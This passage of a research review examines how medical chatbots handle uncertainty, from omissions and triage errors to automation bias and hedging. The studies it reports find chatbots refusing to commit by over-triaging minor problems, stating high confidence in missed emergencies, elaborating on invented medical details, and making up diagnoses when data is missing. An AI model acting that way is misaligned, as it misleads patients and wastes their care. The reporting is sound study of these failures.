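More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the share was higher among the weaker models. Omissions are hard for patients to catch because there is no statement to look up or ask a pharmacist about. For example, a chatbot might give someone with a bladder infection the right antibiotic, dose and duration, but not warn them that fever and back pain could mean the infection has reached the kidneys. Every sentence in the answer would be true, and the patient would notice the missing warning only if they already knew to expect it.

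Most of the confidence measures described earlier would also miss this gap, because they score only the words the model produced. A model can be justifiably confident in every sentence of an incomplete answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that is usually accurate makes the problem worse, because people come to trust it and an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

ChatGPT probably gave no warning to a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he came to the emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. His blood chloride appeared far too high because the standard test also counts bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape,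 and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

As he improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt but found advice only on cutting sodium, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride. He bought the sodium bromide online and used it for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, about 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well without antipsychotic medication two weeks after going home.

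His doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The answer had a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The answer was dangerous mainly because it did not establish whether the user intended to eat the bromide. In response to questions for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

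One such case proves little about how often chatbots cause harm, because doctors publish unusual cases, and someone whom a chatbot talks out of eating bromide never appears in a medical journal. Even in this case, it is uncertain whether the chatbot caused the harm. The man had studied nutrition, had already decided to eliminate chloride and was on an extremely restrictive diet, and the record of his conversation is missing. The doctors' test shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could suggest bromide, but they could not establish whether he had used that model or its successor, both of which are now long out of date.

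### Physicians with an AI assistant

A doctor and a model might each supply what the other leaves out. Wu and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 101 US physicians in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The order varied between physicians, and the same software graded the plans.

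The main score, $F_1$, combines precision $P$, the share of a plan's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, with recall $R$, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision and recall both weight each action by the harm at stake, with 24 points for severe, 8 for moderate and 1 for mild. Suppose a patient needs three actions, one of each weight, and a plan includes only the moderate and mild ones and nothing inappropriate. Precision is 1, but recall is $9/33 \approx 0.27$, so $F_1$ is about 0.43.

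Physicians scored modestly higher when they could use AI, whether GPT-5.4 or tools of their own choice, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. In transcripts from 72 physicians, the 222 exchanges with the assistant averaged only 1.8 messages each. Many appropriate recommendations appeared in the chat but not in the physician's plan.

This trial gave better evidence that doctors left out good advice than that they accepted too much from the machine, which is the usual concern about automation bias. Adding every GPT-5.4 recommendation to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either achieved alone, so the two tended to miss different things. That combined score was calculated afterwards, and a real doctor should not accept every suggestion. The score also rewards completeness, which a busy physician writing a short plan for a study has little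 reason to pursue. Still, having a human reviewer did not guarantee that the useful parts of an AI answer reached the final plan.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch, using 60 short written patient cases, or vignettes. These covered 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

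Each vignette ran under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in total. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to reach, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms. The prompt demanded one of four answers:

- A: home care is enough
- B: an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: a medical assessment within 24 to 48 hours
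- D: emergency care immediately

Three physicians set the correct level in advance, allowing two adjacent levels for the half of the vignettes that they considered borderline.

In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was right in 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases, in the middle of the scale, but in only 35% of A cases and 48% of D cases, at the two ends. Its errors in A cases were mostly advising people with minor complaints to see a doctor they did not need, and it never sent them to an emergency department. Its errors in D cases, which were emergencies, caused much more alarm because it advised waiting up to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

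Asthma accounted for 28 of these 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and in one version blood tests showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses.

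The researchers also found that other people's opinions could change the advice. In borderline cases the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the patient quoted a friend or relative, compared with 3.3% otherwise. After accounting for differences between vignettes, they estimated that the odds of a shift were 11.7 times higher, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The evidence is weaker for Ramaswamy and colleagues' main interpretation, that the shifts came from people playing symptoms down. The quoted opinions included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts in borderline cases were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifted answers that followed a quoted opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Quoted opinions had no significant effect in clear cases.

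*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reported that ChatGPT Health rated more than half of the cases needing emergency care as less urgent than they were. The announcement did not mention that this figure was based on few emergencies. According to Pulse Today, a British publication for family doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

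*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed objection. The 64 emergency responses came from just four vignettes, all about asthma or ketoacidosis, each repeated under 16 conditions. The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message, choose a letter and not ask questions, which is rarely how people use a chatbot. To find out how much these restrictions mattered, the researchers ran two studies on other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

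In the first study, five models answered 17 newly written scenarios. They chose the right level of care in 63.6% of responses to the exam-style prompt and in 70.1% when the question read like a patient's message and they could answer freely. In one asthma case, changing only the answer format changed some models' answers sharply. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

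For the second study the researchers used the 60 original vignettes, six models and four formats. A physician checked that the patient-style versions conveyed the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that did not. Two LLMs converted the free-text answers into letters. This time the free-text answers to patient-style messages had the lowest accuracy:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
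| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original template with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores triage performance, but they now say the evidence does not support this in general. They give several reasons for the opposite results. The first study used different and sparser cases, and changed the system's instructions along with the answer format. Converting free-text answers into letters also introduced errors that affected only those answers.

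That conversion matters a great deal for the emergencies. All the free-text answers scored as under-triage had received a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeking care that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the LLM judges scored these answers as advice to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who followed the advice promptly could reach hospital quickly, but one who noticed only the word "today" might lose several hours.

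The 52% figure therefore covers only two conditions, one product and one prompt, and is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. For other models on the same four vignettes, the rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on format. But the critique did not test ChatGPT Health, so it does not refute the finding about that product. It also cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

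The asthma finding also holds up better than the overall percentage. When the vignette gave symptoms alone, the six models recommended the emergency department in only 7 of 42 responses across all four formats. Doctors disagreed about whether the other 35 were wrong. The three physicians in the original study considered the case an emergency, while the physician who audited answers for the critique thought option C was appropriate. For ketoacidosis, all six models chose the emergency department every time they were given the original prompt in the second study, but that study used only one of the 16 conditions for each vignette. When the researchers ran all 16 on the version without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time and Claude Opus only nine times, so errors on ketoacidosis were not unique to ChatGPT Health.

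The critique does not address a separate finding about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes, and less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for those who had not. This result covers only one product in January 2026, but it is harder to attribute to scoring because checking for a banner does not require converting prose into a letter.

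### Patient questions put to newer models

A test from July 2026 avoids several of these problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) entered 150 questions about breathing problems into three chatbots' public websites. The questions used patients' wording, the chatbots answered freely, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Fifty of the questions described emergencies, instead of four. They repeated every question in a new conversation about ten days later.

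| Model | Clinically acceptable answers | Major safety errors | Emergencies under-triaged | Same clinical advice when asked again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22% | 84.7% |

A major safety error was one that could change what a patient does and increase the risk of serious harm, such as false reassurance or unsafe advice about oxygen. It counted even if the answer included a general disclaimer. Even the best model made such errors in five of its 150 answers and under-triaged four of the 50 emergencies. About one time in seven, Grok's second answer would have led the patient to do something different (last column).

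Xiao and colleagues deliberately included far more emergencies than chatbots are normally asked about, so the overall error rates would probably be lower in everyday use. They also kept only the first reply, even if the chatbot asked for more information, which penalises a model that would have given the right advice after one more message. But everyday use could also produce errors that this study missed, because its questions contained enough detail for a clinical judgement, while members of the public in an Oxford trial often left out relevant symptoms. The researchers could verify only the model name shown on each website, and the companies may have changed the underlying system since.

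Products built for clinicians may do better on triage as well. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergency responses on the ChatGPT Health benchmark. All the errors came from versions of the vignettes without test results. The difference from 52% is large, but it is based on the same four vignettes.

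### High confidence in missed psychiatric emergencies

In March 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric vignettes. Urgency in psychiatric cases depends mostly on what people report and much less on measurements. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each one into a message from the patient or a relative, with every fact needed to judge the case's urgency. The chatbots had to choose one of four levels of urgency and state their confidence.

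The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same few vignettes recur across chatbots. Many of the 23 responses acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. ChatGPT Health's responses about asthma followed similar reasoning.

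Of the 786 errors at all levels of urgency, 763 were too cautious. The chatbots chose the right level for only 20% of the cases that needed attention within a week, and usually recommended faster care instead. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to recommend unnecessarily urgent care more often. A developer can therefore reduce missed emergencies by making a model more cautious, but users who repeatedly get urgent warnings about minor problems may eventually stop believing them.

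The chatbots' confidence ratings were almost useless as a guide for users. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, although nearly half of their answers differed from the intended level. Some of those differences were debatable, since pairs of clinicians who rated the vignettes agreed only 63% of the time. But the uniformly high confidence is harder to justify when many of the cases were ambiguous even to professionals.

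The miss rate in real conversations is probably higher than 5.5%. The messages had a median length of 564 words and left out nothing important, whereas a person in a crisis may write one sentence or not realise that anything is wrong. The chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies when the researchers removed the triage instructions and asked only for a recommendation about next steps.

### Accepting invented details

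An overconfident model may also build on false information in the question. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one made-up medical detail into otherwise ordinary clinical cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, an older and generally less capable model.

Patients may unintentionally give a chatbot false details because they misheard a diagnosis, confused two drug names or repeated a term from an unreliable website. If the chatbot then fluently explains a non-existent condition, the patient has what looks like independent confirmation of the mistake. A doctor who had never heard of the condition would probably ask where the patient had come across it.

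Models can also fill in information the user never supplied. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked several LLMs about a medical image without attaching one. In 18% of cases, the models made up a diagnosis from the person's age, sex and race instead of asking for the image.

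Some of this behaviour is easy to change. Omar and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate of accepting invented details from 65% to 7.67% with a single additional prompt. The prompt did not change the model's medical knowledge, so GPT-5 could apparently already handle most of the invented details correctly but did not do so by default. Few patients would think to add such a prompt, so developers would have to add it and check that it does not make the model dismiss rare conditions that patients really have.

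## How patients read and act on uncertain advice

Most of the tests above graded answers to questions that researchers wrote. A patient has to decide what to tell the chatbot and what to do with a reply that may list several possibilities. People lose a lot of information at both steps, and warnings about uncertainty help less than one might hope.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models perform alone with how well people perform when using them. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two scenarios each from a set of ten. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not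 know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own, chose a level of care, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site in Britain.

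When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs. In choosing the right level of care, no group using a model differed significantly from the control group. Across all groups, about 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

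Someone who copied the models' own choices of care exactly would have been right only 56.3% of the time. Bean and colleagues conclude on the project's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for identifying conditions, but found no clear difference for choosing care. GPT-4o users were still more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

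### Where the information was lost

The transcripts make it possible to locate the losses, because the researchers also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

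The rate was about 95% when the researchers described the case and about 69% when a participant did. It then roughly halved between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Performance dropped in conversation partly because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants gave only part of the relevant information at first. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, since patients can't be expected to know which details matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

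The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another gave a British participant part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then had to choose among them. Their final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance. The scoring may slightly exaggerate the loss of correct suggestions at this step, because an answer counted as right if it included one correct condition. This favours long lists, and participants wrote short ones although the question asked for every relevant condition.

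*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, describes answers that mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, which makes it hard for a lay reader to tell what to do now. Laypeople may also be poor judges of answer quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the Oxford transcripts.

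Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain called a subarachnoid haemorrhage, to GPT-4o in slightly different words and got opposite advice. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a typical sign of such a bleed. The advice to rest was still wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which the doctors had listed for this scenario. Neither participant could have known that a different wording would reverse the advice.

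### Newer models and real symptoms

The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the three models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using those models would do better.

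Benchmark scores can't show how well patients will act on a model's advice. In the trial, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. LLMs playing the patients did not reproduce the human results either. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores for each scenario had no relationship to the human ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that scripted patients have another flaw, because they reveal the decisive facts on schedule whether or not the model asks for them.

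The closest thing to a follow-up with real patients is probably *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that offered Fitbit app users a symptom checker built on Gemini. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four asked follow-up questions or required several exchanges before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

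The four versions that sought more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. It made no significant difference whether they followed the standard questions that doctors learn or chose their own. An answer counted as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the one that the person reported getting from a healthcare provider. In 517 cases the researchers also showed the transcripts to clinicians, whose lists were accurate less often than the AI's. However, those clinicians couldn't examine or question the patients.

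This is good evidence that a model's follow-up questions can recover much of what users leave out. It doesn't show that people then make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the AI's list, not what users understood or did. A patient given five diagnoses must still choose among them, which many of the Oxford participants failed to do correctly. The user-led version also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already an old model by the time the study ended.

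### Automation bias

The Oxford participants often failed to use good suggestions. Automation bias can also make people accept bad ones, because someone who expects a machine to be right checks its advice less and misses errors they could have caught on their own.

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Some participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of those answers were wrong. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people who never saw its answers were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw them without any hedging were right 33.0% of the time, probably because they largely stopped searching for themselves. Participants reported basing 92.9% of their answers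 on their own internet search when they had no AI, and 19.1% when they did.

When the AI was right, seeing its answer raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%, so relying on it was not foolish in general, but people couldn't tell when not to. Professional training doesn't fully solve this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both improved accuracy and false reliance among 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The researchers had not warned them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. In the NOHARM trial, by contrast, physicians mainly left good AI suggestions out of their plans. Even the same person can trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others, because both errors come from the difficulty of judging a particular answer.

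### Hedges, numbers and reasons

If a model could flag its doubtful answers, people might check those and accept the rest. Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of hedge. For some participants, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with a general one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
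| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy. The effects of general hedges were in the same direction but too small to be statistically reliable. This may be because people read general hedges as being about the question, whereas "I'm not sure" draws attention to the system. Participants who saw general hedges were less likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's limitations (7.4% against 20.7%).

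The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a wrong answer was no more likely to carry one than a right answer. The hedges therefore worked by making people more careful, and with an AI that was wrong half the time, more care was bound to help. With a model that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste people's time and sometimes lead them to reject a correct answer. Hedges that appear more often on wrong answers should do better than those in the experiment, but whether models can produce such hedges depends on the calibration problems described earlier.

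How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

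Hedges may have weaker effects in realistic medical advice. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey in which 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, rated 15 short chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. One tentative reply said a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants thought this inaccurate advice was accurate. When a reassuring diagnosis includes "probably", readers may notice mainly the reassurance. But the replies differed in several ways at once and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of tone.

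A numerical confidence estimate is more precise than a hedge, but it can make people trust an answer more than they should. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer. Seeing the answer alone raised their accuracy by 6 percentage points and their confidence by 11. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their accuracy rose by 7.5 points to 69.9%, and their confidence rose by 16 points to 84.5%.

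Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three more detailed displays, using medical questions and an AI that was again wrong half the time. The 192 participants, all with a university degree and none with a medical job, saw one of four versions:

- **No uncertainty shown.** People were right 65.7% of the time and clicked on a source link for 55.7% of the questions.
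- **One score for the whole answer.** This made people less confident in their own answers but had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the AI.
- **A score for each step in the reasoning.** People clicked on links for only 31.8% of the questions and also searched the web less.
- **Highlighting on uncertain words.** People agreed with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% when they saw no uncertainty.

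None of the displays improved accuracy. The score for each step comes closest to giving reasons for doubt, but its effect on checking is worrying because participants seem to have treated the display as a substitute for looking things up. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and the researchers deliberately kept its overconfidence, so better scores might have helped more. The result is still a reason for caution about products that display whatever confidence their model reports.

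Ranges have had less attention in these experiments. Denecke and Gabarron suggest probability ranges as a clearer alternative to tentative wording, but did not test them. A range can also give different information from a confidence score. "I am 70% sure this is a virus" describes the model's confidence, while "Of 100 people with these symptoms, between 5 and 10 have pneumonia" (invented figures) describes the patient's situation, which is closer to what doctors try to convey. Such a range needs real data on similar patients, but a model can make one up as fluently as it writes anything else.

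### Disclaimers on every answer

Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation. The statement is true, but it can't help anyone decide which answer to doubt. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry the disclaimer, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{disclaimer}) = \frac{10}{100} = P(\text{wrong})$$

and the reader knows no more about this answer than before. Now suppose the chatbot instead hedges 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. A hedged answer is wrong in 6 of 15 cases, or 40%, and an answer without a hedge is wrong in 4 of 85, or about 5%. The hedges are far from perfect, yet they tell the reader where to spend the effort of checking.

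A general warning could still be useful to someone who doesn't know that chatbots make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning has more effect in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026). They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the standard one-line warning or a set of cards that explained particular risks with example conversations. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

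The cards lowered average trust in LLMs for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But people did not become more confident about when to rely on an LLM (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). Adding an explanation of how LLMs produce these errors made no significant difference. Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

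The effects also depended on the reader. Before any warning, people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, which is probably an improvement. Only the better-informed participants became more confident in deciding when to rely on an LLM, while people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. Lower confidence is not necessarily bad in someone who was overconfident, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

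### What a patient needs to be told

People in medicine have long argued about how much doubt and risk a doctor must disclose. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of an obstetrician who had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician believed that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, meaning mainly those a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. It added that bombarding a patient with technical information does not meet this duty.

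The ruling concerned doctors, but its moral reasoning applies fairly well to a chatbot's uncertain answers. Someone who reads "this is a migraine" may go to bed, when they might have gone to hospital had the answer said "this is probably a migraine, but I can't rule out a bleed". If the chatbot leaves out the doubt, its developer has in effect decided how much risk the user will take. People differ in how much risk they accept, and a parent alone with a sick child may reasonably want more caution than the average user. On this view, patients are entitled to know about the doubt even if it leads them to a different choice from the one a doctor would advise.

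Current models may disclose less about uncertainty in the cases where it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that LLMs are less likely to explain probabilities when a case is more severe or when the user sounds anxious. This is partly defensible, because a person with crushing chest pain needs to read "call an ambulance now", and a paragraph of percentages could delay them. But an anxious user with a less urgent problem still has a decision to make, and shouldn't get less information because they sound worried.

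The most practical objection to full disclosure is that constant hedging confuses people. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that long answers contain many claims, and the reader has to work out which doubts matter and what to do about them. If every sentence carries a "may" or a "possibly", the one serious doubt is hard to find. Some people are affected more than others, as shown by those whom Zhou and colleagues' cards left less sure of themselves. A rule meant to help patients decide by requiring a model to state every uncertainty could therefore leave some of them less able to do so.

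The concern that admitting uncertainty will frighten patients is a weaker objection. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial with surgical patients, compared supportive conversation with a structured explanation of AI information, including that it may be general or uncertain and that the clinical team remains responsible. Patients who got the explanation felt less uncertain about AI information and trusted the team more. Members of the public who advised the researchers said that uncertainty causes anxiety when nobody explains it. The reported effect is unusually large, and these patients had a clinical team to turn to, which a chatbot user at home may not. Still, the trial suggests that explaining uncertainty can reassure people more than hiding it.

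Some of Kim and colleagues' participants also suspected that the AI hedged to avoid blame if it turned out to be wrong. Disclaimers can be used to protect the company in this way. One reply in Denecke and Gabarron's survey told the user that heartburn is "never dangerous" and to ignore it, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion, which left the false claim uncorrected. OpenAI's response to the bromide poisoning also relied on its terms of use. Such warnings make users responsible for judging the advice without helping them judge it.

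These objections apply much more to indiscriminate hedging than to disclosing uncertainty. A reasonable standard is for a chatbot to state the doubts that could change what the person does, why they exist, and what would settle them. For the headache in the Oxford trial, it might say: "I can't tell whether this is an emergency, because you haven't said how quickly the pain began. If it became severe within a minute or so, call an ambulance. A stiff neck also needs urgent care, even if the pain came on slowly." This is hardly longer than a standard disclaimer with a suggestion to rest, and it gives the reader something to act on. Unless the user asks, a chatbot can leave out doubts that don't affect the decision, such as which of two harmless viruses is causing a cold.

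This standard can't cover errors that a model repeats consistently, because they produce no uncertainty to report. Users can decide freely in those cases only if they know something about the product's record. The company has a duty to inform them, and it can do so by testing the product and publishing how often it fails on different kinds of question. Someone who is short of breath and wondering whether to wait until morning could make some use of the under-triage rates that Xiao and colleagues measured for breathing problems.

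## How inequities in health data reach a model's advice

An LLM can give worse advice to some people without anyone intending it. The model learns from text that doctors, researchers and patients wrote in unequal health systems. Developers then adjust it using ratings from people who have blind spots, and it handles some users' languages and writing styles better than others. The evidence that current models are affected is strong for some of these problems and weak for others.

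### Groups missing from research

Medical research covers some people better than others. *Digital health promotion* mentions heart trials that favoured men over women, and *Toward equitable digital health* warns that an algorithm trained mainly on data from large city hospitals may perform poorly for rural patients and in primary care. If most published accounts of a disease describe men, an LLM learns from little text about how the disease differs in women and may present the male pattern as the usual one. The resulting uncertainty about women is epistemic, because more research would reduce it, but a woman reading the answer sees no sign of it.

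Images and devices have similar gaps. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, skin-diagnosis systems trained mostly on light skin do worse on darker skin, and so do the dermatologists who label the training images. Those dermatologists would therefore miss some of the systems' errors if asked to check them. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Someone who types a normal reading from a home oximeter into a chatbot may get false reassurance, even if the model itself is unbiased.

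### Judgements written into clinical notes

A medical record contains opinions as well as measurements. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to be in severe pain passes on a doubt that the next reader may adopt. Clinical tools and chatbots linked to medical records use the same notes.

These doubts matter a great deal for pain, which no test can measure. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that racial and ethnic minority patients in the United States get less pain treatment than White patients. In one study, half of the White medical students and junior doctors sampled believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. In an emergency department where men and women had similar pain scores, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men.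 When such judgements are written into a patient's record, they look like facts about the patient.

Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which stigmatising language about a patient led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. Even a single sentence could do this, and stronger language had a larger effect. Their own tests of 17 newer models, which changed only the patient's stated race, sex or name, detected no difference in pain ratings. Both findings can be true, because the word "Black" may not affect a model's advice even when a sceptical sentence written by a biased doctor does.

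### Race-based medicine in the training text

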